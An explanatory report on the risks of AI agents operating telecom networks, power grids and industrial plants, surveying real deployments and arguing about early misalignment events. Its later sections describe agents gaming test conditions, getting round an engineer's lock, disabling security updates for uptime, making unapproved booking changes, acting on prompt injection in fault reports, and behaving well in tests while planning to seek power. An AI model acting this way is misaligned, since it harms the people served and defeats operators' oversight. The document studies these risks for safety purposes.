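# Risks of AI agents operating communications networks, power grids and industrial plants

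## What are AI agents, and what systems would they operate?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools that change things outside it. Most current agents are built on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, which can read instructions, write code and choose which program to run next. Telecom operators have begun to let such agents change live network equipment, and researchers are building and testing agents for power grids and industrial plants. Commands in these systems have physical effects, such as shutting off a transmitter, opening a breaker or closing a valve. The risks covered here are accidents and misalignment. A misaligned system competently pursues something other than what its developers or operators intended.

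Adjusting a mobile antenna is a small example of how an agent could turn measurements into a physical change. A cell's antenna is mounted on a mast and points slightly downwards, at an angle that largely determines how far the cell reaches. To improve coverage, an agent would start with the signal strength that phones report, often with their position, and the network's records of dropped calls and the load on each cell. Suppose these data show that one cell reaches too far and interferes with its neighbour. The agent tests a few angles in a simulator, chooses 7 degrees instead of the current 4, and sends the new value to the network's management software. A small motor then tilts the beam further down. If the antenna is 30 metres up, the centre of the beam now meets flat ground about 245 metres from the mast instead of about 430.

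Phones in the strip between those distances move to a neighbouring cell, if one reaches them. *Agentic Wireless Optimization* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect when the network puts a station to sleep. Neighbouring stations take over its users, may have to transmit at higher power to serve them, and may fail to serve them at all. A phone that has lost all signal cannot report measurements until it finds a signal again, so the agent's next batch may make coverage look better than it is.

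### Three kinds of automation

Antenna tilt has long been a target for automation. *Site-Specific Cell Shaping* (2026) recounts that earlier methods adjusted the angle using explicit models and prescribed search rules, and that later ones trained a controller by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and strengthens those that earn higher scores. AI agents are the newest approach. One useful way to distinguish the three approaches is by what each can do that its designer did not write down.

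Fixed automation can take only the actions written into its rules, which an engineer can read. Industrial controllers run "ladder logic", a notation for rules such as "if the tank is above this mark, close the inlet". Power grids have remedial action schemes, which Jay Giri describes in an article on real-time grid management as predesigned responses triggered by certain adverse conditions. These systems still surprise people, through bugs or situations nobody thought of.

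The designer of a trained controller specifies the score it should optimize and the settings it can change, and training determines how it chooses those settings. A tilt controller trained this way may choose an angle no engineer would have chosen, for reasons that are hard to work out from its internals, but it can still only set angles.

A language-model agent composes its own sequence of steps. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes its environment, reasons about what to do, acts through a tool, updates its memory, and repeats. The paper identifies the ability to create and execute new action sequences as the main difference from traditional automation. For instance, the research prototype *Grid-Agent* (2025) looks for overloads and voltage problems in a simulated grid and tries to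 fix them by some combination of switching lines, scheduling batteries and asking customers to use less power. Its developers present it as exploratory and do not claim it is ready for production. An agent that also has a tool for running code can do roughly whatever its permissions allow.

The three kinds also mix, because an agent can produce fixed automation. Guo and colleagues gave an agent a library of standard numerical methods and a beamforming problem, in which a station has to aim its signal so that every user receives enough of it at the lowest total power. The agent was allowed ten candidate programs, including two supplied as starting points. It revised its designs based on test results and kept the ninth, a short list of if-then rules with thresholds on the numbers of antennas and users. On 96 radio channels not used in development, this program needed about as much transmit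 power as one of the slower standard methods and took much less time. Because the program runs without the language model, it is in effect fixed automation with rules that no engineer wrote.

### The layers of control

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers arrange it in layers, usually following the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes each level of the model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from seven countries.

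In a chemical plant, for example, a storage tank's fill-level sensor and inlet valve are at level 0, with the other field devices. At level 1, a programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer, reads the sensor and drives the valve many times a minute. At level 2, an operator watches the tank on a screen and can change its target fill level. Level 2 also contains the supervisory software that polls the controllers and raises alarms, known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Level 3 covers the whole site and includes production scheduling and the "historian", a database of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the ordinary business systems that handle orders and budgets.

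CISA places predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3, in jobs such as spotting a failing pump early, and places language models and agents mostly at levels 4 and 5, often working on data exported from the plant. This would put an agent several levels away from the valves. How much this separation protects the plant depends on how the levels are connected. If business software is allowed to send a new target down to a controller at level 1, the controller will carry it out just as it would an operator's, because it cannot check where the target came from.

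A telecom network is divided differently, into radio, transport and core parts. The radio part consists of antennas and base stations. The transport part is the fibre, microwave links and routers that carry traffic between sites. The core is the computer systems that check who a subscriber is, track which cell a phone is in, and connect calls and data sessions. Antennas and radios correspond roughly to level 0, the software in a base station to level 1, the network management system to levels 2 and 3, and billing to the business levels.

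The fit is loose because a modern core is mostly software in data centres, where a wrong setting can take effect without moving a valve or motor. Some jobs also cut across all the parts. "Network slicing" divides one physical network into several virtual ones with different service guarantees, and *Large Language Models for Next-Generation Wireless Network Management* (2025) describes it as the continual allocation of radio, computing and transport resources among the slices. An agent that manages slices therefore controls several parts of the network at once.

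### How fast control has to be

Power grids are the clearest case of control at many speeds, because supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. In North America, every generator on a connected grid turns in step at 60 cycles per second. When a large one fails, the others slow down and the frequency drops. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the continent, describes the response in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). The momentum of the spinning machines cushions the fall for the first several seconds. Governors, which work like a car's cruise control, feed the generators more energy and stop the decline. A computer in the control centre then restores normal frequency over some minutes by sending new instructions to power stations (automatic generation control). Finally, operators bring up reserves to replace the reserves already used.

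Protective relays, the substation devices that detect a short circuit and disconnect the damaged line, are faster than any of this. At the highest voltages, they typically sense and clear a fault in three to four cycles, according to EPRI, the US utilities' research institute. Long-term planning covers up to 20 years, according to training slides from ESMAP, the World Bank's energy programme. The table combines these figures with Giri's for control-room software. Its last column is a judgement based on the measured speeds discussed below the table.

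| Control | Timescale | Could a language-model agent act in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | 3–4 cycles (50–67 milliseconds at 60 Hz) | No |
| Governors | Begin within seconds; main effect over 10–60 seconds | No |
| Automatic generation control | A new calculation every 4–10 seconds; effect over 1–10 minutes | Too slow for each cycle, fast enough to change its settings |
| Market dispatch | Updates about every minute | Borderline |
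| Deployment of reserves | 10 minutes to hours | Yes |
| Day-ahead scheduling | About a day | Yes |
| Long-term planning | 1–20 years | Yes |

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), from Argonne National Laboratory, measured the speed of actual agents. It connected language models to standard power-flow software and asked them for the five most damaging single-line failures in a test grid with 118 nodes. Six models of that year took between 25 and 93 seconds. In a logged run of a simpler task, the answer took 33 seconds and the solver accounted for only 3.4 of them, so most of the delay came from the language model and the traffic around it. Newer models may well reduce that delay, but the measured agents were still several hundred times slower than a relay.

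In the rough division given in Johnson's (2023) workshop slides, automatic controls act within cycles to seconds and human operators within tens of minutes to hours. At 25 to 93 seconds, the agent is too slow to replace the automation but much faster than the people. Giri notes that automatic generation control is the only application in the control centre that measures and acts without a person in between; the others mostly present their results to an operator. The operator's role is therefore the natural one for an agent to take on, and an operator who shared it with an agent could find that several decisions had been made before they had finished thinking about the first.

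A slow agent can still affect the fast layers through their settings, which control how strongly a governor reacts and at what point a relay trips. An agent may take a minute to change a relay setting, but that setting determines what the relay does in the 50 milliseconds after the next fault. Guo and colleagues recommend this kind of split for radio networks. Dedicated solvers would handle the split-second work of beamforming and scheduling, and the agent would configure and revise them in a slower loop, where decisions such as which stations to switch on hold for minutes to hours. This is sensible engineering, but it also means that the fast systems can act on an agent's mistake within a fraction of a second.

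### Malfunction, misalignment and misuse

Suppose drivers on a rural road lose mobile service one night because an agent has switched the local base station to sleep mode. The operator had asked the agent to save energy while keeping service above a minimum standard. The outage could have three quite different explanations.

In the first case, the agent made an arithmetic error. Engineers state signal quality in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 20 decibels means a factor of 100. The agent read it as a factor of 20, so a neighbouring station whose signal was far too weak passed the check. Guo and colleagues list confusing linear and decibel units among the errors to expect from such agents, and warn that it can go unnoticed because the solver returns a valid answer to the wrong problem. This is a malfunction, because the system tried to do what the operator wanted and failed.

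In the second story nothing is broken, but the agent pursues a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what the operator wants. The target is energy saved, and the operator wants a cheaper network that still works. In the scheme that Guo and colleagues sketch, the agent tests each pattern of sleeping stations under "representative operating conditions" and rejects the patterns that fail. Suppose the agent has some say over which conditions count as representative, and it leaves out the rare busy nights on rural roads because the patterns that then pass save more energy. The agent is misaligned even though its calculations are right, the tests pass and the energy bill falls. This example is hypothetical, and the scheme is a concept that its designers have not yet run on a network.

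In the third story, someone who knew that the agent reads fault reports hid an instruction in one, telling the agent to shut the station down. Security engineers call this prompt injection. It is a form of misuse because a person intended the harm.

Malfunction and misalignment need different remedies. Better arithmetic fixes the malfunction, and a more capable agent will probably make fewer such errors. Greater capability doesn't fix misalignment by itself and could make it worse, since the agent gets better at finding the pattern that scores well. Official guidance has so far concentrated on malfunctions and attacks. CISA's table of AI risks in plants covers manipulation by attackers, models that drift out of date and invented facts. Because of the risk of invented facts, CISA concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The table has no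 entry for a system that works well towards the wrong target. Al-Refai and colleagues partly address this gap by proposing a "goal-drift score", meant to detect an agent's gradual departure from its intended objective.

Someone still has to work out which account is correct, and that can be hard even in a test. When Jin and colleagues compared six models, five identified the same critical lines and a worst overload of 137 per cent. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, identified a slightly different set and a worst overload of 165 per cent. Either GPT-5 Mini was wrong or the other five had missed the worst case, and the paper leaves both possibilities open because it had no reference answer. The test grid has fewer than 200 lines and transformers, so an engineer could find out by running every outage through a solver. A real grid has many thousands, and an agent working on it would produce a new analysis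 every minute or so.

Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge AI work when it is too complex, or there is too much of it, to check unaided. In one such method, a second AI system looks for faults in a plan made by the first, so that an engineer can decide whether a specific objection is right without redoing the whole analysis.

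## How much do agents already control?

An agent's authority depends on which tools it has and on whether a person must approve their use. Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools by their effect in *How are AI agents used?* Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Action tools made up 27 per cent of use in November 2024 and 65 per cent in February 2026. About 90 per cent of the use was in software and other IT work, so the trend may not hold for tools that control antennas or valves. Stein also notes that tools alone don't determine how independent an agent is. An agent that can tilt an antenna may have to wait for an engineer's approval or may act without it, depending on how the operator has set it up.

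An agent can have one of four degrees of authority: it can read data and report on it, recommend a change, make the change after a person approves it, or act alone. Telecom operators have gone furthest and let some agents act alone on live equipment. Grid operators use agents for advice. In industrial plants, the best-known systems that act alone are trained controllers. Nearly all the performance figures below were self-reported by operators or suppliers announcing a product.

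### Telecom networks

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian is one of the better-documented agents that change a live network. (RAN stands for radio access network.) It went live in Germany in November 2025 and runs on Gemini 2.5, a language model from Google. Deutsche Telekom describes it as several agents that divide the work into three steps:

1. One agent searches online directories and social media for upcoming public events in Germany. It lists them with their locations and estimated sizes, and checks the entries automatically.
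2. Another component compares the expected crowd with the capacity of the antennas nearby. It also watches the load in real time and recommends changes where a site is likely to fill up.
3. A further agent carries out the changes, for example by reallocating network resources or adjusting a configuration, and records what it did and what happened.

Deutsche Telekom describes RAN Guardian's corrective actions as autonomous and does not mention engineers approving them first, so the system belongs among those that act without human approval.

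Deutsche Telekom (2026) reports that RAN Guardian used this authority to take over 100 remediation actions at Christmas markets in its first month. That is three or four a day, few enough for an engineer to review afterwards. During the Carnival season in February 2026, it identified about 130 events and parades that each expected more than 10,000 people. It checked in advance the 611 mobile sites that served them and monitored most of them live. Five sites, fewer than one in a hundred, reached peak load, and RAN Guardian adjusted only those five.

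Deutsche Telekom also credits the agent with identifying 237,000 "events" for 2026. These are almost certainly public gatherings, though network engineers also call alarms and faults events. The agent first looks for public events, and Deutsche Telekom illustrates the number with Carnival parades. "For 2026" also fits a calendar for the whole year, with about 650 gatherings a day. TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026) gave the number as events identified "so far during 2026", which would have meant nearly 4,000 a day by the start of March. On either reading, the figure counts calendar entries, and the number of repairs is far smaller.

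The claims about speed are also vague. At the launch, Deutsche Telekom said that processes which had taken roughly an hour now took a few minutes. Four months later it said that managing a major event took around a minute instead of hours, an improvement of more than 95 per cent. Cutting an hour to three minutes is a 95 per cent improvement, so the two claims may describe much the same improvement. Deutsche Telekom doesn't say when it starts and stops timing, or how many changes made service worse or had to be reversed by engineers. The 100 actions therefore show that the agent has authority, but not how well it uses it.

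Deutsche Telekom is extending RAN Guardian to its other European networks, starting with the Czech Republic and Croatia. It has also built a broader successor, MINDR (Multi-Agentic Intelligent Network Diagnostics and Remediation). MINDR's agents combine data from the radio, transport and core networks, look for the cause of a problem, and support what Deutsche Telekom calls "controlled remediation". By March 2026 the company had tested MINDR and planned the first production releases for later that year.

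MINDR's wider reach matters more than its better diagnosis, because a wrong setting in the core could affect subscribers across the country, while one at a base station affects the phones around it. Deutsche Telekom hasn't published which core settings MINDR may change, or whether an engineer has to approve changes first.

Other operators let software change far more equipment, though it is less clear that the software is an agent. When a winter storm cut off power to more than a million customers in the United States in January 2026, T-Mobile's network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep people connected. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026) quotes this figure from John Saw, the company's technology chief. Checking every adjustment for one minute would have taken an engineer 500 hours. Saw doesn't say in the article what kind of software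 chose the adjustments or whether anyone approved them in batches.

Verizon is installing a common platform for such software, the Ericsson Intelligent Controller, across its whole US network. The platform runs small programs called rApps that each manage an aspect of the radio network. Verizon planned the national rollout for 2026, according to Ericsson's announcement, reprinted by Investing News Network as *Verizon and Ericsson partner to transform AI-native Autonomous Networks*. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) listed the rollout among that week's major deployments.

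One of the rApps, the cell shaper, adjusts the pattern of an antenna's beams. Ericsson calls its operation in the field "fully autonomous, 24/7 closed-loop", which means that it repeatedly measures the network and changes a setting without waiting for a person. Ericsson reports download speeds up to 8.9 per cent higher and upload speeds up to 8 per cent higher, but gives no averages. It does not claim that a language model chooses the beam patterns, and the job resembles that of trained tilt controllers, so the rollout is better evidence of autonomous control than of AI agents.

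Agents could still gain access to the equipment through the controller. Verizon plans to test and deploy more rApps, including one that detects abnormal cell behavior, one that explains the cause and one that optimizes the settings. Ericsson also sells a version of its rApps with built-in agents. Engineers type a request in ordinary language, and the system translates it into instructions for the network. TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson's Agentic rApp as a Service to the test* reports that Vivo, Telefónica's Brazilian operator, has been testing this version.

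In 2025, Verizon deployed an energy-saving program from Samsung that can switch off parts of a live network. The program, which runs on a controller made by Qualcomm, learns the traffic pattern of each place and sets a threshold below which it can turn off a cell or one of its transmission paths. It turns the equipment back on when traffic rises past the threshold. A program like this could leave someone without a signal even if it doesn't use a language model. In field tests, it saved 15 per cent of the energy on average and up to 35 per cent per sector in quiet periods, according to Verizon's own figures in TelecomTV's *Verizon adds AI smarts with Qualcomm's RIC*.

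NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, uses an agent that more clearly has the authority to act alone. The company's fixed wireless service gets worse when the atmosphere bends radio signals off course, an effect called ducting. Ericsson supplied an agent that predicts the loss of quality, finds its cause, writes a fix and applies it. If the fix fails, the system reverses it automatically. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) reports that all this happens "without human intervention in the standard operational flow". People still set the objective and handle whatever falls outside that flow, but how often they have to step in is not public.

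Many operators still use agents only for advice. O2 Telefónica in Germany built a Network Operations Agent that suggests diagnostic steps and possible solutions based on earlier cases. According to RCR Wireless, engineers use these suggestions to decide what to do. O2 Telefónica wants the system to help it process more incidents automatically, which would mean the system acts in some cases instead of only making recommendations.

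### How autonomous are telecom networks as a whole?

TM Forum, a telecom industry association, maintains the industry's scale of autonomous network levels, which runs from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous). The scale covers five activities: noticing what is happening, analysing why, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision, and setting the goal. At level 4 the system does the first four itself and shares goal-setting with people. At level 5 it also sets the goals itself.

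A level 4 certificate covers one job in one part of the network, so announcements of level 4 often make a network sound more autonomous than it is. An operator can hold two certificates and still run most of its network at level 2. NBN Co earned its certificate in June 2026 for maintaining the quality of one service on its fixed wireless network. By that month, TM Forum had awarded 40 such certificates to 17 operators, according to Telecoms Tech News.

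Estimates for whole networks are lower, and they vary. TM Forum places most operators between levels 2 and 3. In its survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21 per cent put their company at level 3 or above overall, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. Bain's *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks* puts most operators at level 1 to 2. The consultancy Accenture found 79 per cent of operators at level 0 or 1, according to Fierce Network.

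The disagreement is unsurprising because most of the scores come from operators grading themselves. TM Forum has found its evaluation tool too subjective and not detailed enough, and is revising it. Operators also choose which jobs to submit, and presumably submit stronger ones first. That may be why the jobs in Bain's data average 3.7 while most operators are two levels lower overall.

Bain's scores for individual jobs, drawn from 45 operators that used TM Forum's tool, are a better guide to what software controls. Energy saving averages 3.9, fault management 2.7 and network change management only 1.9. Change management covers the whole process of altering equipment or its configuration, from setting up a new service to upgrading the network. Saving energy also means changing live equipment, as when Verizon's program turns off a cell, but it repeats the same small change. So operators appear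 to trust software with repeated adjustments whose effects they know, and to keep people in charge of unusual or far-reaching changes. But Bain attributes the low score for change management to old support systems, the mixture of suppliers and data scattered across departments, so caution may not be the main reason, and better integration could remove the obstacle quite quickly.

People also remain in charge of exceptions. The research firm TeckNexus tracks 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling. NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* recommends explicit approval thresholds for higher-risk parts of a network, so that operators can review proposed changes before they reach the live network. NVIDIA sells the hardware and software for such agents, so it has no obvious interest in exaggerating the need for approval.

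### Power grids

The most advanced public example of agents in a grid operator's daily work is at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Its agents help review outage requests. When the owner of a power station or line wants to take it out of service, for example for maintenance, the grid operator has to check that the rest of the grid can manage without it. More than 500 requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment arrive every day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Analysts spend around 40 hours on the reviews for each day of outages, or three to four minutes per request.

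*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes a set of agents that the software supplier OATI built for grid operations. One writes a nightly report on the next day's outages and flags anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources. A third monitors critical outages and raises an alert when conditions change. OATI calls a further group "autonomous agents". These start work without a request from a person, but in Khuhro's description they only analyse, monitor and advise, and don't switch any equipment.

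According to Khuhro, a senior vice-president at OATI, the system processes more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, about one per second. The human reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision, but the agents can still affect the grid by influencing those decisions. If a reviewer checks flagged requests closely and the rest quickly, they could be more likely than before to approve a risky outage that the agents missed.

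This is a bold step by the power industry's standards. DISTRIBUTECH's conference notice *Here, at last* described earlier market-ready applications as mostly customer chatbots and forecasting. Other current projects involve planning. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM, the largest US grid operator, and the utility Duke Energy use AI for parts of the process of connecting new power stations.

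Southern California Edison has worked with ThinkLabs on agents that look for overloads in a simulated copy of its local networks and recommend remedies, such as adding batteries or rearranging lines. An engineer needs about six hours to prepare and run such a study, and customers wait 30 to 35 days, including time in the queue. According to the Los Angeles Times business-content item *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Explore AI-Powered Solutions* (2026), ThinkLabs' agents produce recommendations and a report in under 90 seconds. Someone still has to act on the report.

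Agents that do more than advise exist only in research. *Grid-Agent*'s developers tested its switching and battery actions on standard test networks. GridMind runs analyses in response to questions, and Argonne National Laboratory presents it as a "reasoning co-pilot" for operators. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) counts at least five agent systems for grid operations and planning. Most of them run one simulation, wait for the language model, then run the next. The paper's own system runs several variants at once, so each wait for the model yields more results. A fixed program checks the agent's commands before they run, and an engineer can pause the search or redirect it between rounds.

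Such systems have proved hard to move into control rooms. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) reviews several prototypes, including PowerDAG and XGridAgent, and concludes that deployment at real transmission operators "remains challenging". In July 2026, the US Department of Energy was still funding basic development. POWER magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that the department gave EPRI an award that month for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" aimed at local distribution networks. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services also announced a project that month to test AI tools for grid operators. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that the tests take place in the laboratory's own operations centre.

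As of late 2026, there is no public evidence that a language-model agent switches equipment or dispatches power stations on a live grid on its own. Older automation, such as protective relays and automatic generation control, does act on its own. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators have begun to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, but does not describe how much of this is automatic. Utilities also have less to gain from announcing autonomous operation than telecom operators, who advertise it and collect certificates for it, so the lack of public evidence is a weaker sign that no such agents are in use than it would be in telecoms.

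### Advice without control in air traffic

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has separated advice from control unusually clearly in its new planning tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories). SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion before flights depart, then suggests different routes or departure times. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes the technology as predictive AI, so SMART is probably not an agent in the sense used here. It is still a useful comparison because several people have to approve each suggestion before it takes effect.

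AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and forward recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia. The command centre sends them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to adopt them. Controllers keep aircraft apart as before. The FAA says SMART cannot replace controllers or "take over control of an aircraft", according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*.

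Safety is disputed even when a tool only gives advice and people stay in charge. Such tools can spread across a country in weeks, partly because nobody has to hand over control first. SMART started around Washington on 21 September 2026. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA for details of a planned 90-day evaluation, and asked it to suspend SMART until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. On 10 November, the FAA announced an expansion to all 22 of its en-route control centres, without addressing the questions about testing and training. The FAA said the tool had by then helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each of them ten minutes on average.

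### Industrial plants

A system that gives advice can also be given control later, as happened in Google's data centres. In 2016 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators applied them by hand. The operators found this too much work, and by 2018 the system was sending settings directly to the local control system. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the one it predicted would use the least energy within its safety limits. The local control system checked the settings again before applying them, and operators could take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. The reviewers in California and the managers at air traffic facilities may one day also find approval too much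 work.

In early 2022, a controller made by Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, ran a distillation column for 35 days at a chemical plant of the Japanese company JSR. A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. The controller had learned by reinforcement learning to adjust the valves to keep the product pure and the liquid at the right level, which operators had previously done by hand. ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023.

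Both systems were trained controllers that acted alone and had a narrow job. Yokogawa has since taken the method further, announcing in 2025 that several such controllers, which it calls AI agents, were working at a gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco.

Language models have entered plants through the business systems, which is where CISA's guidance mostly places them. The guidance describes typical and recommended practice, and an individual owner may well have gone further. Plants belong to thousands of private companies, which don't have to disclose what they connect to their controllers.

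The table lists the main systems by how much authority their operators or makers say each one has. Both agents and trained controllers act alone in telecoms, but in the other sectors the only listed systems that act alone in live use are trained controllers.

| System | Operator | Authority | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAN Guardian (agent) | Deutsche Telekom | Acts alone on radio settings | Live since November 2025 |
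| Fixed wireless agent | NBN Co | Acts alone in the standard flow | Validated June 2026 |
| Cell shaper (probably a trained controller) | Verizon | Acts alone on antenna beams | Field results reported November 2026 |
| Energy Saving Manager | Verizon | Acts alone; turns cells off and on | Deployed 2025 |
| Antenna adjustment software | T-Mobile | Changes live antennas; approval unclear | Used January 2026 |
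| MINDR (agents) | Deutsche Telekom | Built to support remediation; approval unclear | Production planned for 2026 |
| Network Operations Agent | O2 Telefónica | Recommends | 2026 |
| Outage review agents | California ISO | Read data and recommend | Live by 2026 |
| ThinkLabs agents | Southern California Edison | Recommend, from simulations | Reported March 2026 |
| GridMind and *Grid-Agent* | None (research) | Analyse or act on simulated grids only | 2025 |
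| SMART (predictive AI) | FAA | Recommends | Started September 2026 |
| Cooling controller | Google | Acts alone within safety limits | 2018 |
| Distillation controller | JSR, later ENEOS Materials | Acts alone on one column | Trial 2022, adopted 2023 |
| Gas plant controllers | Aramco | Act alone on parts of the process | Announced 2025 |

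## Why might some of the first alarming misalignment events come from infrastructure?

Some telecom operators already let agents change live equipment without asking first. The argument that such agents could cause some of the first alarming misalignment events has no single founding statement. Security agencies, industry bodies and AI researchers have each supplied parts of it, often while writing about something else. Put together, it has five premises:

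1. Operators give agents standing authority, meaning permission to act without a fresh approval each time.
2. Agents pursue proxy objectives that leave out rare harms.
3. Many agents work on the same network and affect one another through it.
4. Old equipment and divided ownership create situations that the agents never met in training.
5. The physical effects are visible, costly and hard to reverse.

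Some of these premises are much better supported than others. How far they carry the conclusion also depends on what "alarming" and "misalignment" mean.

### Two senses of "alarming"

An event can be alarming because it does serious harm or because it gives clear evidence that a system pursued a goal nobody intended, and either can happen without the other.

Wam Voster, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, expects a misconfigured AI system to shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, the Czech magazine Computertrends reports in *Chybující AI?*. He expects the cause to be a well-meaning engineer, a faulty update script or a misplaced decimal point. For example, a forecasting model might misclassify rising demand as instability and disconnect whole regions. Voster's forecast includes no probability or method, so the date deserves little weight. Such an event is plausible,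 but it would result from human error in configuring the system rather than from misalignment.

In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a booking system to reserve classes at an Australian gym outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, treated this as an example of goal misalignment, although the only known harm was the customer's lost place.

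Events that do little harm can still be valuable. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the term "warning shots" for early, tangible evidence that AI systems tend to act against people's intentions. Getting such evidence early gives researchers and governments more time to respond, although recognizing a problem does not solve it. The most worrying tendency would be to behave well in tests while planning to seek power once deployed. To do that, a system would need a fairly sophisticated understanding of itself and of the difference between a test and real use. An energy-saving agent that neglects a rural road would be a warning about badly chosen targets, but it would reveal very little about whether other systems are planning to seek power.

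### A test for misalignment

Researchers don't all use the word "misalignment" in the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reserves it for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Harm that the system causes without realizing it counts as a mistake. The broader definition used here does not depend on what the system knows. Four questions help to place an event on either definition:

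- What did the operator tell the agent to do, and within what limits?
- What could the agent know about the consequences?
- Did it act against an intention that it knew about?
- When something blocked it, did it persist?

In the earlier example, an agent put a rural base station to sleep. If the operator asked only for lower energy use, and the agent had no data on the road's busy nights, the fault lies in the instruction and the data. The agent still pursued the wrong target, but the outage shows almost nothing about how it treats its operator's wishes. If the agent had instead read the traffic records and the minimum service standard, and still left the busy nights out of its tests, it would have acted against a known intention, which is misalignment on both definitions. If an engineer then locked the station on, and the agent responded by reducing the transmitter's power almost to nothing,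 ignorance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

When an agent's command is refused, finding a new route to the same result is much better evidence of misalignment than repeating the command, because a faulty program may also repeat it, sometimes thousands of times. TM Forum's *The AI did not “go rogue”*, an opinion piece on the 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, recommends that telecom operators count it as a failure when an agent reaches its objective by an unauthorized or unsafe route. Operators who followed this rule would find some misaligned behaviour before it did any damage.

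Investigators usually find it hardest to establish what the agent knew. They can check whether a fact was in the data the agent read, but it is harder to check whether the agent used it. Rerunning the case may not help, because an agent can respond differently to the same instruction. Even in the gym case, the directorate does not say whether the assistant had recognized the booking limit as a rule or had simply found that the system would accept the change.

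### Standing authority

A model's tendencies do harm only if its tools allow it to act on them. Stein points out that a misaligned agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its users but can't act itself. So the argument holds only if operators grant permissions generously, and there is some evidence that organizations do.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, warns that organizations often grant permissions too broadly when they design a system. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. The company reviews these permissions only once, at launch, and other agents come to trust whatever the purchasing agent does. An attacker exploits the arrangement in the scenario, but a misaligned agent would have the same permissions.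 The guidance is about office IT, though, and a utility may well control access to its circuit breakers more strictly than access to its invoices.

Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that companies are moving AI in physical plants from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents for battery farms, solar farms, wind farms and mines. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Lee names no installation and runs Dragos, an industrial control security company that sells the kind of monitoring he recommends.

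The obvious objection is that infrastructure adopts new technology slowly. The public record supports this for power grids and industrial plants, where agents mostly give advice. Official guidance also encourages caution. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of physical equipment unless a person is in the loop, and the Australian guidance recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), argues instead that adoption is outpacing the safeguards. But it covers AI in general, including forecasting and fault detection, and the spread of forecasting tools is weak evidence of how many agents can open a breaker.

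The historical comparison is more persuasive. Utilities began gradually connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Even when adoption is slow, operators may not use the extra time to prepare.

A stronger objection is that software companies gave agents wide authority first. Most of the agent use that Stein measured was in software, and the known serious incidents also came from software and test environments. The first clear evidence of an unintended goal can therefore no longer come from infrastructure, but the first case in which such a goal causes serious physical harm still could. An early case is most likely in telecom networks, because agents there already have wide authority.

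### Objectives that leave out rare harms

The Australian guidance gives a hypothetical example of an agent pursuing the wrong target. An organization asks an agent to maximize a system's uptime, and the agent disables security updates because they require a restart. Uptime improves, but the system becomes easier to attack. In TM Forum's telecom example, also hypothetical, an agent that has to reduce congestion as quickly as possible uses capacity that an emergency service needs.

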